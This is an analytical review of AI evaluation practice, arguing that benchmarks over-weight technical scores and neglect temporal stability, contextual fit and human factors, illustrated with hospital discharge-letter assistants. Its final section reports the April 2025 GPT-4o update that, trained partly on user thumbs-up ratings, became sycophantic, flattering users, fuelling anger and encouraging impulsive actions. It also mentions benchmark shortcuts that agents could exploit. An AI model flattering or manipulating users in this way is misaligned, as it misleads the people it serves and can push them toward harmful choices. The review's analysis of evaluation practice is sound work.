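# Why AI evaluation favours easily quantified metrics, and what it neglects: temporal stability, contextual fit and human factors

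## What AI evaluations measure and the argument that they leave out too much

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does something. In most evaluations, the system gets a set of tasks, and a program compares its answers with the right ones to produce a score that people can compare with those of other systems. Developers use these scores to guide their work and to advertise it, buyers use them to choose products, and lawmakers have begun to write them into regulation. Critics argue that the scores miss much of what determines whether a system is worth having, such as whether it keeps working over time, whether it suits the setting where it is used, and how people work with it.

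### From tasks to a ranking

The basic instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a test dataset and a metric. The dataset is separate from the training data and pairs each input with the desired output. The metric turns the model's outputs into a number, and the model with the best number counts as the state of the art. People choose the tasks and write the answers, but the test then runs without them, so a developer can repeat it cheaply many times while building a model.

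CORE-Bench, a typical case, tests AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. Each task gives the agent the code and data behind a research paper and asks it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. The metric is accuracy, the share of tasks solved. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 20 agents on a version with 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39, and several others solved 38, or 97.4%. An agent's score depends on its supporting software as well as its model. The same OpenAI model reached 94.9% with one set of software and 51.3% with another.

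Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### A hospital chooses an assistant for discharge letters

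Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), a hospital doctor estimates that writing one takes 15 to 30 minutes. According to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), one London hospital trust has used such a tool since August 2025, and there are plans to roll it out across the NHS. The family doctors' professional body wants an independent evaluation first, including tests in high-pressure settings.

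The easiest score for the hospital to obtain is ROUGE, a metric that counts how many words and phrases a draft shares with a reference text, here a letter that a doctor wrote for the same patient. The hospital wants to know whether the draft is complete and correct enough for a family doctor to act on. This quality is the construct, the property that the hospital wants to measure. Word overlap is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of another that is harder to measure. It is a poor proxy here because a draft can leave out the one abnormal scan and still share nearly all its wording with the doctor's letter. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, cite several studies in which ROUGE and similar scores correlate poorly with expert clinical judgement.

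Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. Weak validity extends beyond medicine. According to The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*, a review of 445 benchmark papers found weaknesses in almost all of them. Within medicine, *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that strong performance on general tests of clinical summarising does not necessarily carry over to discharge reports.

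Asking doctors to judge the letters comes closer to measuring the construct. At a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, Mehri and colleagues paired doctors' letters for 292 discharges with letters that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model built into the hospital's record system, had generated from the same patients' notes. Two clinicians rated each pair for completeness, correctness and conciseness without knowing which letter was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds of letter, but the totals did not show a difference in trust. Both raters said they would trust the doctor's letter for routine clinical use in 95.5% of cases, and the AI's letter in 85.3%. The researchers suggest that some of that gap may reflect a recognisable AI style more than any fault in the content.

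A rating of the letter, however good, does not measure the tool's deployment value, which is the net benefit it brings to the people and organisations affected by its use, compared with not using it. Here that means the doctors' time saved, the mistakes avoided and introduced, and how useful the letter is to the family doctor, less the cost of buying, checking and maintaining the tool. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly separates technical capability (whether the system finished the task) and system efficiency (how much time and memory it used) from organisational value, which also takes into account supervision, rework, maintenance and the expected harm from errors. The paper acknowledges that its own benchmark covers only capability and efficiency.

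The Groningen study did not measure deployment value either. Mehri and colleagues had planned to measure time, but the record system could not yet provide the data. They also turned editing off, whereas doctors must review and edit every draft in live use.

That review can use up the time saved by drafting with AI. In a trial at Kyoto University Hospital, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned doctors to write documents for simulated eye patients from scratch or to correct AI drafts. Seventeen doctors finished. The unedited drafts were the fastest to produce and the worst in quality. With correction included, discharge summaries took about a minute less than those written from scratch and referral letters about a minute more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Experts rated the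 corrected documents above those written from scratch in most respects. The trial was small and could easily have missed a real time saving, but a hospital would have learned very little from drafting speed alone. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes the general problem that organisations cannot see whether a tool creates value or moves the burden to another part of the work.

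Doctors' own impressions are no more reliable. In a ten-week Stanford pilot, physicians thought the assistant saved them more than ten minutes a letter, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three. Yet the physicians' burnout scores fell. The pilot had no control group, so the assistant may not have caused this. If it did, a hospital that measured only time saved would have undervalued it.

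Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, put part of this idea into a formula. Let *C* be a list of measurements of what a person can do towards a goal in a particular setting, such as decision quality or retention of a skill. The utility of an AI system to that person is the change in each item:

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before)

What *U* measures depends on what "before" means. If the comparison is between a junior doctor's work with and without the assistant at the same point in time, *U* measures how much the tool helps now. If it is between the doctor's unaided letters from before the tool arrived and those from after a year of use, *U* measures whether a skill has improved or declined. These two values can have opposite signs. Mehri and colleagues raise this possibility for letters, because writing them gives junior doctors practice in clinical reasoning. Deployment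 value is broader than *U* for any single user, since it also includes the effects on patients, family doctors and whoever pays.

### What measurement imbalance means

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) defines measurement imbalance as a systemic bias in evaluation frameworks towards "easily quantifiable technical metrics" and away from other dimensions critical to successful deployment. Technical metrics, such as accuracy, task success, response time and memory use, measure a system's own output or operation. The paper bases its diagnosis on a count of 84 papers about evaluating agents and directs it at firms that use benchmark results to support claims of double-digit productivity gains. It names three neglected dimensions in particular.

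Temporal stability is how well a system's performance holds up over time as the system, its inputs and its surroundings change. An assistant that wrote good letters in April may write worse ones in October because the supplier has replaced the model behind it.

Contextual fit is the match between a system and the rules, data, tools, goals and routines of the place where it is used. Even a capable assistant will leave out a crucial blood result if the hospital stores it in a table the assistant cannot read.

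Human factors include how people understand, trust and check a system they work with, and how it changes them. For example, a tired doctor may sign the system's fluent draft without noticing that a drug is missing.

Human factors can also distort seemingly technical measurements. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors edited AI-written and doctor-written summaries of 100 hospital stays to bring them up to a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' drafts, which the paper takes as a sign that the AI drafts were better. But senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Doctors may make fewer edits because of automation bias, the tendency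 to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes, so a low edit rate alone doesn't show that a draft is good.

### The argument, premise by premise

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue from these observations to a conclusion about evidence, and Mondal and Bhardwaj argue independently for much the same one. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Evaluations of AI systems mostly report technical metrics.
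2. They do so because technical metrics are easy to obtain and bring rewards, not because these metrics matter most.
3. Deployment value depends heavily on temporal stability, contextual fit and human factors.
4. Technical scores do not predict deployment value well enough to stand in for it.

Technical scores alone cannot justify deploying a system or claiming that it raises productivity. Evaluators should also measure temporal stability, contextual fit and human factors directly.

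All four premises are largely empirical, though they need different kinds of evidence. A count of published evaluations can test premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is a claim about causes. It also involves Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The conclusion would still follow without premise 2, which is included to answer the objection that experts presumably measure what matters. Premise 3 involves a value judgement, because somebody has to decide whose benefit counts and how to weigh a doctor's exhaustion against the doctor's time.

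The argument depends most on premise 4. If the assistants with the highest scores also turned out to be the most stable, the best suited to each hospital and the easiest to work with, the hospital could still buy based on the score, even if premises 1 to 3 were all true. The score would be a surrogate endpoint, an early, easy measure shown to predict a later outcome that matters, as blood pressure predicts strokes. Measurement scientists call this property predictive validity. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, lists it among the things that researchers have yet to establish for AI agents. This lack of proof doesn't show that scores fail to predict value, but it is enough for the first half of the conclusion, since a buyer who relies on a score needs some reason to think it predicts the outcome.

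The second half of the argument, that evaluators should measure the rest directly, assumes without saying so that direct measurement is practical. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it is in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*. They followed 27 junior eye doctors in Freiburg, Germany, over a year and 15,615 discharge letters, measuring writing speed and the number of review rounds each letter needed before a senior doctor approved it. Speed rose by 7.2 words a minute among the 11 doctors who kept using an AI assistant and by 2.6 among the 16 who did not, while the trend in review rounds did not differ significantly between the groups. The doctors chose their own group, and 13 of the 16 had tried the assistant and stopped using it, so enthusiasm may explain part of the gain. The study is therefore more convincing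 as evidence that a hospital can collect such figures during ordinary work than as evidence that the assistant made doctors faster.

According to the argument, researchers should make smaller claims when they have not collected the relevant data. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, for example, researchers rated documents but did not systematically record time, workload or editing, so the paper treats a lighter burden on doctors as yet to be demonstrated.

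Benchmarks can still be useful even if this argument is right. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues call technical metrics necessary, and they do not dispute what agents can do. If an assistant invents diagnoses in a quick test, the hospital can reject it before doctors spend time on it. Mehri and colleagues defend their design on similar grounds, saying they wanted to know whether the raw drafts were acceptable before studying how doctors edit them. The follow-up, *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), piloted the tool and found that doctors took it up readily. Adoption is also a proxy, since people can be keen on a tool that saves them nothing.

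### How it differs from other complaints about benchmarks

Three better-known complaints concern the quality of the test itself. Tabassi and colleagues warn that if a model's training data included the questions and solutions, a high score may reflect memorisation. Scores can also bunch near the maximum, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Finally, questions can have wrong answer keys or be impossible to solve.

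Test-makers can fix all of these problems within the exam format by writing new, harder or better questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was created because leading models were nearing the top of older tests. Its harder questions still did not justify conclusions beyond the tasks it contained. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that the exam came with a warning against reading high scores as evidence of broader autonomous ability.

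Even after CORE-Bench was repaired, its accuracy score left out important information about the agents. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks of the original test and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in a file the agent could read. After they corrected or removed these, the top scores stayed near the maximum, as they did on a second set of tasks drawn mostly from other fields of research. But accuracy did not measure how well the agents judged their own work, and they judged it badly. Across repeated runs they succeeded 93% of the time while reporting an average confidence of 32.1%. Accuracy also did not measure how much an agent helps a person. To test that, the researchers ran a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, in which people working with an agent finished in less than half the time.

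Similarly, the hospital could test its assistants on patients whose records no model was trained on, with error-free reference letters and a scoring scale that leaves ample room for improvement, and still not know whether a doctor at the end of a night shift will read the draft before signing it.

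## How far evaluations concentrate on technical metrics

Premise 1, that evaluations of AI systems mostly report technical metrics, is the easiest of the four to test, because it can be checked by collecting published evaluations and counting what each one measured. Research groups have done this for AI agents, language models and medical uses. Nearly all of them found that evaluations favour technical metrics, though the apparent size of the imbalance depends a good deal on which evaluations they collected and how they classified them.

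### The review of 84 papers

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues searched Google Scholar and a large preprint server for papers in English, published between January 2023 and April 2025, that proposed or applied a way of evaluating AI agents. Their searches combined terms such as "AI agents" with terms such as "evaluation", "benchmark" and "metric". Two reviewers screened 138 papers and agreed on 85% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. That left 84 academic articles and industry publications.

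The reviewers then checked each paper against a list of yes/no questions in four categories: technical performance, human-centred evaluation, safety and governance, and economic impact. A single "yes" was enough for a paper to count as covering a category. They found technical metrics in 83% of papers, safety metrics in 53%, and human-centred and economic metrics in 30% each. Only 15% of papers had both technical and human-centred metrics, and 5%, or about four papers, had any longitudinal element, meaning measurement repeated over time. Of the technical metrics, 72% referred to a formal benchmark, while only 18% of human-centred metrics and 12% of economic ones used a validated instrument, such as a questionnaire that researchers had already tested.

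This kind of coding records whether a metric is present but not how much of the paper it takes up, so a short satisfaction survey counts the same as a year of observation. The search terms may also have biased the sample towards papers that introduce benchmarks, because those papers will use the word "benchmark" in their abstracts, while a three-month study of nurses working with an agent may not.

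### Totals that do not fit their parts

The review also reports figures for academic and industry papers separately, and these do not agree with the totals.

| Share of papers reporting | All papers | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical metrics | 83% | 96% | 87% |
| Human-centred metrics | 30% | 34% | 57% |
| Economic metrics | 30% | 14% | 39% |
| Both technical and human-centred metrics | 15% | at least 30% | at least 44% |

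The two minimums in the bottom row are not in the paper but follow from its other figures. If 96% of academic papers report technical metrics and 34% report human-centred ones, the shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the papers must report both. In general:

share with both ≥ share with technical + share with human-centred − 100%

The overall percentage for two groups combined must lie between the percentages for each group. The overall economic percentage does, but the technical and human-centred ones are each lower than the percentages for both groups. The discrepancy is larger for papers with both kinds of metric, where the overall figure is 15% although one group is at 30% or more and the other at 44% or more.

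Different denominators could explain some of the mismatch. The text presents the totals as shares of the 84 qualifying papers, but the caption of the chart that breaks them down gives N = 138, the number screened. If the totals are shares of 138 and the subgroup figures are shares of 84, the technical total represents about 115 papers. That is possible if the reviewers also coded the papers they rejected and found fewer technical metrics in them. The human-centred total could fit in the same way. The 15% total could not, because 15% of 138 is 21 papers and the subgroup figures require about 25 among the 84 alone. A third group of papers, neither academic nor industry, is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to make up nearly half the sample and the paper describes all 84 as academic or industry. According to the paper, the coded records accompany it, so a recount could resolve the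 mismatch.

Until someone does that, the 15% figure is not safe to quote. Technical metrics are still more common than human-centred ones in every column, by 53 percentage points overall, 62 in academic papers and 30 in industry papers. But the paper targets industry's productivity claims, and by its own count more than half of industry publications included a human-centred measure, which is awkward for its thesis.

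### What the categories hide

The 30% figure for human-centred evaluation probably overstates how often researchers studied real people. Under the checklist, a paper qualified if "human users (or proxies)" took part, and a proxy could be a language model that estimated how satisfied a person would be. The reviewers flagged papers that used a language model this way, but the 30% includes them.

The checklist also has no category for temporal stability or contextual fit, although the paper's conclusions depend on both and its proposed framework gives each its own axis. It covers parts of contextual fit under other categories, counting workflow integration as human-centred, regulatory compliance as safety, and return on investment as economic. No question on the checklist determines what makes a study longitudinal, so it is unclear what the 5% refers to. The review is therefore reasonable evidence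 that agent evaluations neglect human factors, but it provides only weak evidence that they neglect temporal stability and almost none that they neglect contextual fit.

### What language-model benchmarks contain

The review of 445 benchmark papers mentioned earlier, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), is larger and documents its method more fully. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

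Exact matching, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to a stored one, contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Human ratings contributed in 13.0% and were the only method in 1.8%. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

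Bean and colleagues included only papers that introduced a benchmark, which made it almost certain that the sample would favour automatic scoring. Their figures describe what benchmarks contain, so they cannot show that researchers seldom study users in other ways. The percentages are also approximate, since when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

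The same selection problem does not affect the findings on construct validity, because a benchmark can be automatic and still come with reasons to trust it. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but ask for more care in interpreting its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

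### Whether benchmarks measure what their names promise

Counting an evaluation as covering "bias" or "safety" assumes that the label is accurate. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested such labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same property should rank models in much the same order, and that tests of different properties should agree less. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and calculated a Spearman correlation for every pair. The correlation is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. They dropped eight benchmarks on which scores had bunched together or answer formats had distorted the results, and analysed the other 48.

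Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as they agreed among themselves, so the two labels do not distinguish separate abilities. Pairs of safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias or refusal (declining harmful requests), often had correlations near or below zero. The way a benchmark was scored predicted its results better than its subject did. In a regression on both, sharing a score format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept.

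Desai and colleagues also checked individual benchmarks for a wrong label. For a benchmark *b* they calculated

*R*(*b*) = average |ρ| with benchmarks of the suspected concept − average |ρ| with other benchmarks of its stated concept

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. A positive *R* suggests that the label is wrong. For BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, the accuracy score had an *R* of 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. The questions themselves suggest why. One mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and the model has to pick which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text does not settle it. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that simply reasons badly. The method does not condemn everything it touches: OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, kept its label against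 every alternative they tried.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A reviewer who counts this as a fairness evaluation is counting something close to a second reasoning score. The figure of 53% for agent papers with safety metrics could be too high for the same reason. Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and that a concept like bias may have several largely unrelated parts, in which case a weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is bad.

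### Help with checking the answer

Broad categories can also miss a specific gap. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 16 prominent benchmarks, most of which test alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend). Two coders from outside the team scored each benchmark on eight aspects of working with a user, giving 0 if it ignored the aspect, 1 if it touched on it and 2 if it measured it explicitly. Their agreement was high, at 0.87.

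All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on verification support, which means helping the user check an answer, for instance by citing sources or signalling doubt. Fifteen scored 0 on letting the user steer how the model works, and the other, τ-bench, scored 1. For the hospital's discharge letters, verification support might mean linking each sentence of the draft to the note it came from, so that the night-shift doctor could review it much faster. Adding these links would not raise a supplier's score on any of the 16 benchmarks.

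A benchmark can use realistic data and still neglect interaction. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations with real users, but it scores single responses against a checklist and received only 2 points out of 16. The few benchmarks that examine interaction each cover a different part of it. For example, CURATe tests whether a model keeps track of safety-critical facts about a particular user, and Common Ground tests how a person and a model repair misunderstandings.

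The coding scheme comes from research on human-computer interaction, including the team's own, and the coders applied it strictly. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another scheme would produce a different audit. A zero also doesn't mean that models fail to support checking, since they might do it well without anyone scoring it. So the team ran an experiment with three models and 180 transcripts. The results show that buyers can't assume good instructions will work on any model. Instructions to support checking raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to the maximum of 2 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33.

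### Counts in health care

Medicine has the most counts of what evaluations measure, and they are the closest to the hospital's problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) categorised 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Of these, 95.4% evaluated accuracy, 15.8% evaluated fairness, bias or toxicity, and 4.6% evaluated deployment considerations. Only 1.2% evaluated calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was showing medical knowledge, often by answering licensing exam questions. Four studies looked at clinical note-taking.

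Bedi and colleagues assigned these categories mainly from titles and abstracts, with GPT-4 as a second reader, and checked the methods sections when the labels disagreed. They could have missed that a study measured doctors' workload if its abstract didn't mention it. Such omissions would exaggerate how much accuracy dominates, but they probably don't explain a gap of 90 points.

The literature has grown a great deal since. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Some of the rise from 5% to 23% may be progress, but the two teams selected and classified studies differently. A review of one speciality, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found similar proportions: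 94.1% of 187 studies assessed accuracy, 2.7% assessed calibration and 24.1% used real patient data. Evaluators evidently do go beyond accuracy when a tool's purpose makes the need obvious, since 19 of the 20 studies on ophthalmic education assessed readability and usability.

Human involvement in an evaluation can easily be mistaken for a study of human factors. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical systems that look up documents before answering. People evaluated the system in 94 of them, or 59.9%, which is double the share in the agent review. But 140 of the 157 took place entirely offline, away from clinical work. In most of the 94, people were grading the output, as the two clinicians in Groningen did, and not relying on the system in their own work.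 Only 26 of the 94 reported how well their raters agreed. Medical agents have been tested even less in clinical work. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 in simulated settings, 30 on past patient data and six pilot deployments.

The only count that points the other way, in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, covers just 19 studies of systems that combine speech recognition with a language model, for example to write up a consultation. Human evaluators assessed the language model's output in 14 of the studies, six used satisfaction questionnaires, and four simulated a clinical workflow. Documents are hard to grade by exact matching, so researchers may have had little choice but to ask people. A hospital buying a letter-writing tool may therefore find somewhat better evidence than it would expect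 from the medical literature as a whole.

### Which jobs the tasks come from

The counts above all concern how evaluators score a system. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines the tasks used to test agents. The researchers took 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in a US government database, which lists 1,016. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten.

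The benchmark tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management supplies 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is done on a computer. Benchmarks also concentrate on the skills of finding information and working with computers, and they rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues concede that better programming agents could speed up work in many other fields, so employment shares are not a perfect target for benchmarks.

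A poor match between test tasks and jobs is a separate problem from measurement imbalance, because a benchmark could sample every occupation in the country and still report only accuracy. The mismatch is still relevant to contextual fit, since a score on software repositories is weak evidence of how well a system would perform in a law firm or a hospital ward.

Newer benchmarks have moved towards paid work. *JobBench* (2026) describes several, including GDPval, in which experts grade economically valuable tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which scores complete freelance-style projects. In Wang and colleagues' data, GDPval, with just 220 tasks, had the broadest coverage of skills and tied for the broadest coverage of work domains. These benchmarks largely address the complaint that test tasks are unrepresentative. But they still score the finished product, so they do not measure how long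 a client spent checking it or whether the work would be as good six months later.

### Influence and private testing

A count of papers gives an obscure study the same weight as a benchmark that every large developer reports, so the totals would exaggerate the problem if the influential evaluations were broader than the rest. The evidence on prominent benchmarks suggests that they are not. Vishwarupe and colleagues found no measurement of verification support in the well-known benchmarks they picked, and BBQ accuracy matters because developers report it so often. Choosing which benchmarks counted as prominent was a judgement, however, and nobody has weighted a full count by how often developers or buyers use each result. If GDPval influences decisions far more than its 220 tasks suggest, the tasks that shape those decisions are closer to paid work than Wang and colleagues' totals imply.

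Private testing is harder to assess because companies publish little about how they watch customers use their products, compare versions on live traffic and track what each version costs. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary methods may make their sample unrepresentative, and Bean and colleagues note that their conference papers miss benchmarks that industry labs release without peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, response times and customer retention show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. This is plausible, but they do not count what companies measure. The little evidence available favours the companies, since industry papers in the 84-paper review were more likely than academic ones to include human-centred and economic metrics.

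Premise 1 therefore holds for published evaluations, but whether it holds for private ones is unknown. This restriction weakens the overall argument less than it might seem. A hospital cannot base a purchase on results it has never seen, and a company that publicly cites a benchmark to support a productivity claim has to defend that claim with public evidence.

Counts of published work support the premise unevenly. Chen and colleagues' review spans the whole period that Bedi and colleagues covered, so the counts overlap and their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests. Even so, only very large errors in classifying the studies would overturn the finding that evaluators usually measure correctness and seldom study a system in live use. The evidence that they neglect contextual fit is indirect, based on the scarcity of live studies and the narrow range of jobs in the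 tests. The evidence on temporal stability consists of about four papers in one review, with no stated rule for including them.

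## Why easily quantified metrics win

According to premise 2, evaluators report technical metrics because these are easy to obtain and bring rewards, not because they matter most. Counting papers can't show whether this is true. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues see a bias towards "automatable, replicable, and leaderboard-friendly" metrics in the 84 papers they reviewed, but the counts would look the same if evaluators had chosen accuracy because it most needed checking. Supporting the premise requires mechanisms that would lead people to measure what is easy even when they know that something else matters.

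### Cheap tests and expensive people

Because developers repeat tests so often, the cost of each run matters a great deal. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an extreme case. The research group EleutherAI published 154 saved versions of each of its 16 Pythia models so that others could study how abilities develop during training. Testing one ability across all of them takes 2,464 runs, which is feasible for a program but not for a panel of doctors reading discharge letters. Question-and-answer tests can also be shortened with little loss of accuracy. Researchers cut MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

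Studies of people are hard to run even with funding. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 57 software developers at $50 an hour to measure how much AI speeds up their work. So many developers refused to work without AI that METR considers its estimate unreliable and probably too low. The pay, down from $150 an hour in its earlier study, may have put off others, and the timings were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR is now redesigning the study.

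However, price explains less of the preference for easily quantified metrics than it used to. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees, which is still modest. But Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. At METR's rate, that would buy 190 hours of a developer's time. Wages are only part of the cost of a user study, but a group that can afford PaperBench could probably afford a small one. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, which suggests that companies will pay for an expensive score if enough people are watching it.

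### Scores that others can repeat and rank

An automatic test also lets outsiders repeat a result. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) built shared testing software, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and published every log. Outsiders could not repeat the Freiburg study of junior eye doctors in the same way, because those doctors now have another year of experience.

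Much of this repeatability exists only in principle. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Cost has also become a barrier. Running every test on the agent leaderboard eight times, to see how consistent the agents are, would cost roughly $320,000, and Hugging Face argues that lack of money already limits academic groups and journalists before lack of technical skill does.

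Scores also put very different systems on one scale. In a 1998 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. It makes comparison quick but drops whatever doesn't convert. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that most agent evaluations reduce capability to one number, which hides how much computing the agent could use before it had to stop.

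Hugging Face reports that most leaderboards leave out cost, though dollars per run are about as easy to count as correct answers. This can hide large differences. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one agent reached 40% accuracy at a cost of $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171, but a ranking by accuracy places them close together. Ease of measurement can't explain why cost is left out. Among the metrics that are easy to measure, evaluators tend to choose the ones that bring rewards.

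### What a high score earns

Researchers need publications, and Eriksson and colleagues collect complaints that careful evaluation takes time away from publishing new models and that publication has come to depend more on numbers than on insight. Developers also often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model. If the model becomes popular, the benchmark can become standard because other researchers cite and reuse it, whether or not it suits their purpose.

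AI companies need customers and investors, and a top benchmark ranking is easy to advertise. Many benchmarks come from industry and focus on tasks with a high potential economic return.

Buyers could feel a similar pressure to favour easily quantified metrics. Suppose the hospital rejects the cheaper of two assistants and the losing supplier complains. The purchasing manager can defend "it scored four points lower" much more easily than "the night staff didn't like it", even if the night staff were right.

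The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials lean on numbers most heavily when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict rules for cost-benefit analysis while powerful opponents were attacking its projects. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, kept more room for discretion. On this view, numbers appeal partly because they limit personal judgement, so a number can remain appealing even when it measures the wrong thing. AI regulators are likely to feel the same pressure as the Corps. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

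### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also use an automatic score to train the system. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This process needs a vast number of ratings, so a measure that takes six months to collect is of little use.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

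Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who test each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers were uneasy, and it went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The next day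 the company began restoring the old version, and it later called the release "the wrong call".

Some of the testers worried about tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

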